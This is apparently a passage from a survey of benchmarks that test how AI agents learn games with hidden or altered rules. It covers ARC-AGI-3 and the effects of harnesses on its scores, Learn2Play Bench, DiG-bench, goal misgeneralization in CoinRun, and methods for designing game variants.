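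People solved 75% of levels. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65%, and the weakest, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 11%. EMPA solved 64% and DDQN 28%. These rates are only roughly comparable because people had 60 seconds per level, whereas the models had a limited number of steps and had to win each level twice in a row before moving on.

Botos and colleagues also compared how many steps each player took to win a level for the first time. On their measure, a score of 0 means a player's step counts have the same distribution as people's. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 0.28, EMPA 0.49 and DDQN 3.07. Botos and colleagues conclude that leading language models learn games about as efficiently as people.

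This measure includes only levels that a player eventually won, so a model can do well on it by winning a few easy levels at a human pace. Seven of the eight models came closer to people than EMPA did. One of them was Qwen3.5-9B, although EMPA solved nearly six times as large a share of levels as it did. Solve rates are needed to tell whether a model won many levels at a human pace or only a few.

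The language models also had help from their instructions, which described how such games generally work and gave hints about finding rules. Many of the games had been public for years, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them, although the colour names would have made the games harder to recognise.

People typically needed 32 steps to win a level they had already won, compared with 45 to 88 for the language models. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after a shorter one had appeared in their reasoning. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all.

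## Language-model agents in games with hidden or altered rules

An RL agent learns only from the games it trains on, but a language model's training text probably includes strategy guides and accounts of play for every well-known game. If a language model wins at standard Monopoly, it may be relying on memorized advice about which properties to buy.

Altered rules remove this advantage and can turn it into a handicap. A model that isn't told about the wealth tax at Go will probably play as if it will collect the usual payment. *Mars* (2024), an early test of this kind, changed the survival game Crafter in ways that contradict common sense, so a model that relied on general knowledge would make mistakes.

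### Familiar laws and altered ones

To measure the handicap, researchers need a familiar task and an altered version that is otherwise the same. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs from scientific laws. The agent takes part in a simulated experiment, sees how the results depend on the inputs, and submits a formula that predicts them. The simulator follows the real law in the original version and an altered one in the counterfactual version, as if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The inputs, their ranges and the instructions stay the same.

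The collection has 20 sets of tasks based on classical laws and 24 based on papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. Zhao and colleagues chose the dates so that the papers would be too recent to appear in the models' training data.

They tested each task under three conditions. In the first, the agent gets no observations, so a correct formula must come from recall or a guess. In the second, it gets a fixed set of observations. In the third, it chooses its own experiments and decides when to stop. The table shows how often nine models found the exact formula from four fixed observations, without a list of candidate formulas.

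| Source of the law | Original law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Classical science | 58.6% | 0% |
| Recent papers | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that knowing the original law hurts the models once that law changes. The score of zero on altered classical laws supports this, since the models sometimes found altered versions of laws they had never met. But the altered formulas may also be harder to work out, because some contain extra transformations or make inputs interact. Success also fell by more than half on laws from recent papers, which the models had not memorised. The classical result is therefore probably due to a combination of interference from memory, a harder problem, and the loss of an answer the models already knew.

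Letting the models choose their own experiments helped only some. On altered laws from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 9.7% to 16.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker OpenAI model, fell from 8.3% to 1.4%.

### Learning from one attempt to the next

Learn2Play Bench uses 20 newly written text games to avoid the problem of recall. The agent receives only a goal and a list of permitted actions. In Poisoner, for example, it serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts or refuses. Li and colleagues gave each agent ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others. They repeated the series three times, and the agent began each series with an empty memory.

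They report four measures. Suppose an agent scores 20, 40, 30, 60 and 70 in five attempts:

- Its peak is its best score, 70.
- Its average over all the attempts is 44.
- Its gain is 35, the average of the last two attempts (65) minus that of the first two (30).
- Its slope is that of the straight line that best fits the scores. Here the line rises by 12 points per attempt.

Two agents with the same gain can have different slopes, because the slope also depends on the attempts in the middle. The five hardest games count for half of the overall result.

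The table includes three coding harnesses: OpenCode, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They let a model keep files and run programs as well as choose moves. Two more rows show Claude Opus 5 in a simpler harness, with and without records of its earlier attempts. The human players were college students, 21 to 30 for each game.

| Player | Peak | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
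| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Opus 5, full records | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 2.87 |
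| Claude Opus 5, no records | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |

The best students reached the highest peak, but five of the agents had higher averages. Li and colleagues emphasise the peak, and that comparison favours people because the top human figure comes from the one student in each game with the highest peak, while each agent's figure is an average of three series. Three agents had a higher average peak than the best five students, and a typical student presumably did worse than those five.

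Li and colleagues suggest that people explore more, while agents settle on a strategy that works fairly well. In games that stay the same between attempts, people's sequences of actions varied more from one attempt to the next than agents' did (similarity of 0.54 against 0.66). After a worse attempt, people set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. However, the human figures come from the three students with the highest peaks in each game, and this selection favours people who set new records.

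The agents' logs contain examples of giving up too early. In Gemforge, the player combines ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. After several failures, one agent using Opus 5 decided that better gems were impossible and kept making the ones it knew.

The version without records is the control for learning. It can learn within an attempt but forgets everything before the next. It still reached a peak of 53.4, so a fairly high peak does not prove that an agent has learned from earlier attempts. Its gain was −5.1. An agent without memory cannot become steadily worse, so this decline must come from chance or from differences between the versions of a game it played. Differences of a few points between the models' gains are therefore weak evidence that one learns better than another.

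Condensing experience into lessons or procedures did not reliably work better than keeping full records of earlier attempts. With Kimi K3, full records did at least as well on every measure. With Opus 5, two of the condensing methods had higher peaks and averages than full records, so the best way to store experience seems to depend on the model. Summaries can also preserve mistakes. In Gemforge, after a single combination failed, one method added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

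The ten games that keep their rule but change their details between attempts can expose an agent that repeats a successful answer without learning the rule. If the third dish on the menu pleased the king last time, an agent can choose the third dish again without knowing why he liked it. In an unchanged game, it will do as well as an agent that has learned his tastes.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues compared these re-shuffled games with control versions that repeated exactly. Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell from 4.90 in the controls to 2.23 in the re-shuffled games, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. In one game about office politics, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, but Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. The control games alone would have been misleading about which model learned reusable rules, because Sonnet 5 had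 the steeper slope when nothing changed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The agent receives no instructions and must infer both how the game works and what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), whereas the players in Learn2Play Bench know their goal.

Each game has several levels and is played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. In LS20, the player must reach a goal that opens only when a "key", a figure in the corner of the screen, matches the goal's shape, colour and orientation. Some floor tiles rotate the key, and others change its shape or colour. Later levels add complications, so a player who has inferred a slightly wrong rule may pass the first level but fail a later one.

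The score rewards economy as well as success. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, give the calculation for a completed level:

level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)²

If the baseline for a level is 40 actions, an agent that takes 80 earns 25% of the credit, and one that takes 50 earns 64%. An agent earns nothing for an unfinished level, and later levels count for more. An agent that completes every level in no more actions than the baseline scores 100.

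An average person would score below 100. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Anyone who fails a level scores nothing for it, and squaring the ratio heavily penalises players who take more actions. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 on the public games.

The score also does not count anything an agent does between actions. A program can simulate thousands of moves in its own model of the game, and only the moves it makes in the real game count. The score therefore measures how much experience of the real game an agent needs, but not how much computation it uses.

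### The same model in different harnesses

Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The software around the models turned out to be part of the problem, so these scores don't measure only how well the models learn an unfamiliar game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to interpret the game again on every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both settings to keep the reasoning and replace old material with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text.

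Other researchers have gone further by having the model write down its theory of the game as a computer program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness of this kind. It works in a cycle:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next screen after any action.
2. The harness runs the program on every move so far and reports each wrong prediction, so the model can correct its rules.
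3. The model chooses a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a place where it can test a doubtful rule, and the harness searches the program for a route.
4. The harness carries out the route one action at a time and stops at the first result that the program did not predict.

In LS20, for instance, the program may predict that the key will stay orange when the player crosses a tile. If the key turns blue, the harness stops the plan, and the model can use that specific example to revise its rule.

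Zeng and colleagues compared this harness with the official one and with ordinary coding harnesses, using the same models on the 25 public games.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high reasoning | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

In the official harness, the same four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Much of the improvement therefore came from general tools for running code and keeping notes. Schema's cycle of prediction and correction added another 34 to 41 percentage points.

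The researchers then removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The complete harness scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with a written description reduced the score to 58.8%, and removing the search tools reduced it to 59.2%. Letting plans continue after a failed prediction reduced it the most, to 52.4%. On one LS20 level, the agent assumed that it could use refuelling stations repeatedly. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that this was wrong, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

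These results make it hard to argue that the models could not learn the games. They also mean that a score measures a model and its harness together. People designed Schema's cycle, and a model that must be given such a method is less adaptable than one that would devise it alone.

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, asked models to build a complete harness without human help, try it on five games and revise it twice. Results across 27 runs ranged from zero to nearly perfect, so some models can evidently build a strong harness, but not reliably.

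Revising the harness added an average of 8.4 points on the five games the models used for feedback, but only 2.8 on 20 other games. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the revisions may have had no benefit beyond those five games. The models seem to have fitted their harnesses partly to the games they used for feedback.

### Public and private games

People who design a harness can make the same mistake. Anyone can inspect the 25 public games while developing a system, so a high score may reflect choices tailored to those games. ARC Prize keeps other games unpublished and uses a "semi-private" set of them for its official model scores. The table compares scores on the public and semi-private sets in matching harnesses. The public figures come from OpenAI and from Pan and colleagues, and the semi-private ones from ARC Prize.

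| Model and harness | Public games | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, standard harness | 40.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 68.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 100% | 99.9% |

The "provider adapter" is a second official harness that preserves a model's reasoning and summarises long records, much as OpenAI's harness did. In the standard harness, models scored 6 to 11 points higher on the public games. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this for Sol, because its training data ended in February 2026, a month before the public games appeared. The public games may be somewhat easier.

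Mixing scores from the public and semi-private games exaggerates the effect of a harness. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that its program-writing harness raised Sol's score from 7.8% to 93.3%, but the first figure is for the semi-private games and the second is for the public ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games without the harness, so the improvement is still very large but slightly smaller than reported.

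Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead even more. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra had used the provider adapter and Sol the standard harness, and acknowledged making the same comparison in its own coverage. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is well short of perfect but still a big advance over Sol for models released less than two months apart.

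The latest models show the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, without naming the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives separate figures from the foundation's 4 December announcement. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%, so its 97.7% presumably also came from an adapter. The models therefore rank differently in the standard harness than with adapters, where the top scores are too close to the maximum to separate them.

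The fairer harness depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and each model has to decide what to write in its notes. The adapter is closer to how people use these models in practice. It affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum reasoning.

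The best agents now use fewer actions than the human baseline. Astra did so on 96% of levels when run at maximum reasoning with the adapter. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to complete the games.

ARC Prize also ran a competition on a separate set of hidden games, with much stricter limits. Entries had to finish 110 games in nine hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access. According to Faisal, a team called Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. That leaderboard also uses hidden games and is public only in that it shows the scores.

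Frieder's agents used a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model whose weights anyone can download. They tested ideas about a game with short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs. Another entry based on the same model scored only 34.38. Frieder had also given the model further RL training, so the harness alone does not explain the difference, but the difference does show that the base model is a poor predictor of how well an entry will play.

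### Winning without knowing the rules

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), the team behind the weaker entry, examined what their agent understood when it won. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, they replayed recordings of people and the model playing LS20, using the game's own code to see exactly which tiles each player touched.

In one game, the model crossed the white plus that rotates the key, saw a flash and concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal and completed the level. The plus was still there, and the goal had opened because the key now matched it. The goal would have opened under either explanation, so completing the level didn't help the model tell which was right. The model corrected its mistake several turns later.

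A person in the same position stepped back onto the plus. This undid the match and took extra actions, but it also showed that the plus could turn the key again. In 9 of 18 human recordings, the player turned the key again before entering the goal. The model did so in one of four comparable games. The sample is small, and a player may step back by accident or for other reasons.

The example also shows a drawback of scoring by actions. The second step on the plus is a good experiment, but it lowers the score for that level. It is worthwhile only if a better understanding saves actions later.

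Models also sometimes stated a rule correctly but failed to use it. When LS20 introduced a tile that changes the key's colour, the model mentioned it at once in all four recorded model games, but in three of them it walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven people used the tile before going to the goal. Li and colleagues saw a similar gap in Haunted Inn, a Learn2Play game about giving guests safe rooms. Opus 5 listed the relevant taboos correctly, then assigned rooms without planning ahead and left a later guest without a safe room.

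Aioanei and colleagues tried several ways of getting such a model to check its ideas more often. General advice to check did not improve the model's next step, but a note stating the exact fact it had missed often did. When they added such notes and other aids to whole games, the average score rose only from 18.84 to 19.19. Further training made the model check its rules much more often, but it completed fewer levels in the same time.

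Their method for testing a fix is useful for other models too. They restored a failed game to the point just before the mistake and let the model continue ten times with the fix and ten times without it. At four such points, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts without a fix. If they had tried a useless fix once at each point, they would probably have seen about two successes and might have credited the fix.

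A separate test can show whether a player understands a game's rules, which winning alone does not. AutumnBench, a 2025 collection of grid games, lets players explore a game without a score and then tests them on a related task, such as recognising a change in how the game works. A player who has found one winning route but misunderstood the game will probably do badly on such a task.

Pan and colleagues made a similar check on agents that write their rules as programs. They stopped an agent from revising the rules it had learned in two ARC-AGI-3 games. In one game, they changed the layout but not the rules, and the program correctly predicted the next arrangement of tiles in all 4,160 cases. In the other, they changed what a click does, and the program rejected all 4,031 of the resulting moves as inconsistent with the learned rules. The program accepted every normal move in new play of both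 games, so it did not detect the changed moves by rejecting everything unfamiliar.

This is good evidence that the agent had learned the rules of those two games and not just a list of winning moves. But the altered click was easy to detect because it changed 110 or 146 cells instead of 38. A rarer or subtler change would be a harder test.

### Seeing the board and finding the rule

A model can fail at ARC-AGI-3 because it can't work out the rules or because it misreads the picture. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) was designed to avoid the second problem. Its 70 games use short strings of text, often on a single line, so the player does not have to recognise shapes on a large grid. As in ARC-AGI-3, both the rules and the goal are hidden.

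Some of the rules contradict familiar ones. In the classic knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one DiG-bench game, the knaves tell the truth when the knights outnumber them, so a model that assumes the usual rules will draw the wrong conclusions.

Many of the games include a "creative mode", where players can experiment without using up their moves for the level. In one game, the player builds a bridge to cross a barrier, but on the third level the bridge is too short. By experimenting, the player can discover that standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long. Extra moves do not reduce the score, so these games would not penalize an experiment like stepping back onto the plus in LS20.

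To check whether finding the rules was the main difficulty, Battleday and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without a short description of each game's rules and goal. The description contained no advice on how to play. The model won 18 of the 70 games without the description and 69 with it. It could evidently read the text and plan its moves well enough, so nearly all its failures without the description must have come from not discovering the rules. It also hardly used creative mode once it knew the rules.

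The researchers also rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as text, and Gemini beat all five in about as many steps as people took. This suggests that much of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty comes from reading the picture. But someone who turns a picture into text has to decide which objects matter, and those choices may reveal part of the solution. Gemini may also have benefited from better memory, because the basic DiG-bench harness preserves a model's reasoning between moves and ARC-AGI-3's standard harness does not. Testing the original and rewritten games in the same harness would separate the effect of memory from the effect of the text format.

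Harnesses that help with ARC-AGI-3 do not always help with DiG-bench. The Prime Agent harness reached 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5, but on the 20 hardest DiG-bench games it did no better than the basic harness with the same model. Its ability to manage pictures and long records may be less useful when the whole game fits on a few lines.

Schema helped, at least on the 21 public DiG-bench games. With GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning, Zeng and colleagues used it to raise wins from 11 to 19 and cut lives lost from 96 to 34. At maximum reasoning, the basic harness already won 19 games, and Schema won all 21. More reasoning thus gave much of the same improvement as Schema. In Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, by contrast, changing the harness mattered far more.

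At least one person beat each of the 70 games on a first attempt, while Opus 5, the strongest model in the original study, beat 50. This shows that the games are solvable, but it doesn't show that a typical person would solve them, because Battleday and colleagues recruited players through academic contacts and puzzle-solving communities, and some spent more than an hour on a single game.

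## How to design a family of variants

The designer of a set of variants has to decide what to change, how much and when to change it, whether to tell the agent, and who may see the variants before the test. The suites described so far differ on these choices.

| Suite | What changes | How far | When | Is the agent told? | Who can prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAtari | Colours, behaviour of objects, rewards | Often a simplification | After training has ended | No | Anyone, since the variants are public |
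| SAIL-ON Monopoly | Eight kinds of change, from objects to events | Easy, medium and hard grades | At an undisclosed point in 100 games | No | Only the evaluators, apart from some released examples |
| NovPhy | Physics, objects and outside forces | Far enough that the old solution fails | After 1 to 40 normal levels | In some tests | The same research group also builds agents |
| NovGrid | Keys, doors, lava and the effects of actions | The best solution becomes longer or shorter, or keeps its length | During training | No | Anyone |
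| VGDL games of Tsividis and colleagues | Objects, their behaviour and the ways to win | One edit or several | Each person starts on one version, from scratch | No | The researchers wrote both the variants and EMPA |
| ARC-AGI-3 | New games, with complications in later levels | No base game to compare with | From level to level | No | Anyone for 25 games, nobody outside for the rest |

The right choices depend on what the test is for, such as measuring an agent's existing policy or its recovery after a change.

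### Making two explanations predict different play

A variant is most informative when two explanations for an agent's success predict different behaviour in it. In CoinRun, where the coin is usually at the far right, an agent may have learned to seek the coin or only to run right, and moving the coin helps distinguish the two. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with it in random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

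Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. The reward alone would not distinguish this from failures in which the agent dies or gets stuck, so the researchers also recorded where the agent went.

If the coin is placed at random, an agent that runs right will sometimes hit it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and a baseline agent collected it almost as often, in 55.5% of levels. Putting the coin well away from the direct route would make it easier to tell whether an agent is seeking the coin or just running right.

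An agent that ran right might have been heading for the wall, because the coin had always stood next to one. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. PPO also learns to estimate future reward, and that estimate was highest just before the wall. The part of the agent that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had therefore learned different things.

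Sometimes neither behaviour is wrong. In a maze game, the researchers rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Their training had given them no reason to prefer shape to colour, so the result shows which cue they had learned, and it is a failure only if the designer meant them to look for lines.

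A variant can also keep every object and rule and change only the proportions of the objects. In another maze game, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, even though half the keys were useless.

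The same edits can show how much variety an agent needs in training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could find them elsewhere too. But in a maze where the reward was cheese, agents kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese was placed across quite a large area during training.

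### One change or several

If researchers move only the coin, they know what caused any difference in play. Real software usually changes in many ways at once, but Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated the effects in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*. They trained an RL agent, SpireZero, on *Slay the Spire 2*, a single-player card game that its developers regularly update. One update changed 57 cards, 69 items called relics and 35 monsters, and SpireZero's win rate with one character fell by 10 percentage points. The researchers then undid the changes one at a time. Restoring a single card recovered all 10 points, and the other 77 changes they examined for this character had little effect.

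To check whether the effects of separate changes add up, Wang and colleagues built 12 artificial updates, each from a random half of the changes in the real one. The sum of the individual effects closely predicted the effect of each half (correlation 0.98). In Atari, however, Rusu and colleagues found that the effect of one change depended on the others. Designers can't assume that effects add up, but they can check with little effort by testing a few random combinations.

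Researchers also need combined changes to study how an agent relearns. A second update rebalanced 40 cards for another character, and SpireZero's win rate with that character fell from 55% to 21%. No single card accounted for more than a few percentage points of the drop. SpireZero had recovered from the first update within three to five hours of training, but after 300 million more decisions it had regained only 10 of the 34 points it lost after the second. Testing one card at a time would probably have predicted the size of the loss but not the slow recovery. The number of cards may not be the only reason recovery was slow, because the second loss was also more than three times as large as the first.

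Changing a rule back can reveal effects that a single change would miss. The card responsible for the first loss had originally worked alone, and the update made it depend on another card. SpireZero's use of the card halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. When Wang and colleagues restored the original rule, the agent refused the card the first 156 times the game offered it, and it needed 400 to 500 million decisions of further training to return to about half its former use.

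### How large is a change?

The length of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect. In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023) tested short rule changes in VizDoom, a research version of the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. They ran an RL agent for 1,000 games under each rule, without retraining it.

| Added rule | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The player loses 1 health point every 7 turns | 52.6% |
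| The player loses an ammunition clip every 40 turns | 46.0% |
| The game turns the player 90 degrees every 3 turns | 39.8% |
| The player loses 1 health point after moving | 31.5% |
| The player loses 2 health points after rotating | 0.4% |
| After each rotation, the game turns the player another 15 degrees left | 0.0% |

The last rule reduced the agent's performance more than a 90-degree turn every three turns, although it looks milder. The agent rotates 45 degrees at a time, so under this rule a left turn becomes 60 degrees and a right turn becomes 30, which disrupts the aiming it has learned. The game isn't necessarily harder, because turns of 60 and 30 degrees let a player face 12 directions instead of eight. An agent trained on this variant might do well, but Bercasio and colleagues did not test this.

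A change in appearance, by contrast, may require no new strategy, but its effect on play depends on the agent. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes versions of tic-tac-toe with the same possible games but different wording. One replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the game's name. Language models played these versions about as well as the original and often recognized the game from its rules. Turning the player red in Boxing also leaves the best strategy unchanged, yet it ruined the play of PPO agents that learned from pixels.

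Designers can also make a small rule change to disrupt a particular habit. In *CATArena* (2025), a set of tournaments for agents that write code, one variant of bridge lets partners exchange cards, which disrupts the usual signalling conventions. Rule changes of this kind widened the gap between strong and weak agents. The paper attributes this to weak agents' reliance on memorised strategies, but weak agents would also fall behind if the new rules were harder to program.

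### Measuring size and difficulty

Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes measuring how much an agent's knowledge has to change. Imagine writing down what the agent needs to know as briefly as possible, once for the base game and once for the variant. The representation edit distance (RED) is:

RED = amount of editing needed to turn the old description into the new one / length of the new description

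If the new description has 200 symbols and 20 of them differ from the old one, RED is 0.1. To estimate difficulty, Alspector divides RED by a measure of the agent's relevant knowledge and experience, so the same edit counts as harder for an agent that knows less.

RED has the advantage of measuring the change in the solution instead of the change in the rules. But no program can compute the shortest possible description in general, so researchers would have to approximate it with compression software. They would also need a good solution to the variant before they could measure its difficulty. Alspector suggests that the difference in length between the two descriptions might be a simpler estimate of the amount of editing. That difference would be close to zero when a door needs a blue key instead of a yellow one, although a PPO agent in NovGrid needed about 300,000 steps to adapt to this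 change. Alspector acknowledges that RED's predictions still need testing.

Another approach is to measure the complexity of the whole game. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* proposes three kinds of measure: dimensionality, such as the number of possible states and actions; sparsity, such as how few paths lead to the goal; and diversity, or how much situations differ. A single change can raise one measure and lower another. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* gives the example of adding a boulder to a maze, which introduces another kind of object but makes the task easier if the boulder blocks a wrong path.

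The same paper reports an experiment on balancing a pole on a moving cart. The researchers trained agents under one strength of gravity, tested them under another, and recorded how many layers a DQN needed to keep the pole up. Stronger gravity required more layers, while weaker gravity made less difference. This measure does track difficulty for agents, but only because researchers obtain it by training them, so a designer can't use it to predict how hard a variant will be.

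Molineaux and colleagues describe games in a logical language and distinguish changes to how a game works (R-transformations) from changes to its starting situations or scoring (T-transformations). A formal description lets other researchers reproduce a change exactly, but it does not measure difficulty.

In *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues used a similar language, with 24 types of edit, to generate changes automatically. They estimate that a single edit to a standard planning problem about data networks can produce at least 1.57 million versions. They tested 136 of these with a planning program. A few edits made the problems trivial, many made them easier or had little effect, and a few made them slightly harder. All 136 versions were one edit away from the original, so measuring the size of a change by counting edits would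 not have distinguished them.

One measure has done better on a narrower question, how hard a change is to notice. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* calculates this from the physics of an Angry Birds level, and the results agreed with how hard people found it. The measure gives little indication of how hard the level is for an agent to win.

For now, knowing what a particular agent relies on may be more useful than a general formula. Before running SpireZero on the second update, Wang and colleagues read the list of changes and predicted that the agent would perform worse with one character but not with the other five. They were right, though they did not predict how long recovery would take. Li and colleagues instead ran several agents on Learn2Play Bench in a pilot study to identify the five hardest games.

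### Criteria for new games

In their 2025 proposal, Ying and colleagues set out four criteria for games that test how quickly an agent can learn:

- **New structure.** The rules, objects or goals should require the player to form a new understanding of the game, so changing only the layout or a few numbers is not enough.
- **Learnable by people.** An average person should be able to pick up the game. This allows a comparison with human players and excludes arbitrary rules.
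- **Diverse.** Some games should depend on physical reasoning and others on understanding what other players want or believe. Some should come with instructions and others without.
- **Continually regenerated.** A game stops being new once agents have trained on it or on descriptions of it, so researchers need a process that keeps producing more.

The first two criteria are in tension. Ying and colleagues want games that differ substantially from well-known ones such as chess, so that an agent cannot reuse what it knows. They also recommend altering popular games, partly because people will find the variants easier to learn. A familiar base game also helps language models.

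Requiring that people be able to learn the games also limits what such tests can measure. Games chosen to suit human intuition will not test whether an agent can cope with a situation that people find baffling, which it may one day have to do.

### Three ways to produce variants

Writing variants by hand gives the designer the most control. Ying and colleagues cite a project whose researchers wrote 120 variants of grid games such as tic-tac-toe. But the work is slow, and designers tend to think of the same kinds of change.

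A generator can suggest changes that people might overlook, but someone has to discard the useless ones. Bercasio and colleagues combine the two in six steps:

1. A developer describes the game in a formal language.
2. The generator produces at least 100 changes.
3. The developer picks a promising one.
4. The developer programs it into the game.
5. An agent that has learned the base game plays the variant.
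6. If the agent's performance hardly changes, the developer revises or discards the variant.

How long the first step takes depends on the game and the developer's experience. After that, each variant took two to four hours, most of it spent on choosing, programming and testing.

The final step selects the wrong variants for some purposes. It would discard a variant like NovGrid's safe lava, where an agent can keep its old score while missing a better route, and would keep a variant that nobody could win. Bercasio and colleagues classified two of their changes to Monopoly as highly useful after each cut their agent's wins by about 96% or more, but they didn't check whether any other strategy would work.

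Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest three better conditions for a change to a game. It should be relevant, meaning that it affects the score of at least one possible policy. It should be noticeable, meaning that a player can encounter something that would almost never happen in the base game. It should be controllable, meaning that on the variant, some policy does better than the best policy for the base game. Safe lava meets all three, although it would fail NovPhy's stricter rule that the old solution must stop working. An unwinnable game is not controllable. So far, Dannenhauer and colleagues have tested only for relevance.

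Language models can write games as well as suggest changes to them. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) started with 7,500 chart entries from Apple's App Store and 500 games from the online game shop Steam. They kept 100 popular games that a language model judged suitable, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each. A program tested each version for faults, and a person played it and asked for corrections in ordinary language. Each game took about half an hour and an average of 4.7 rounds of correction.

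The researchers then compared 106 people with seven models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. No model averaged as much as 10% of the median human score, but all seven are older than the models that now lead on ARC-AGI-3. The researchers released only 10 of the 100 games to limit preparation.

These results are for the adapted games before any further changes. In a separate demonstration, two undergraduates played 30 of the games and proposed a new rule for a language model to program into each. The researchers did not use these variants to evaluate any models.

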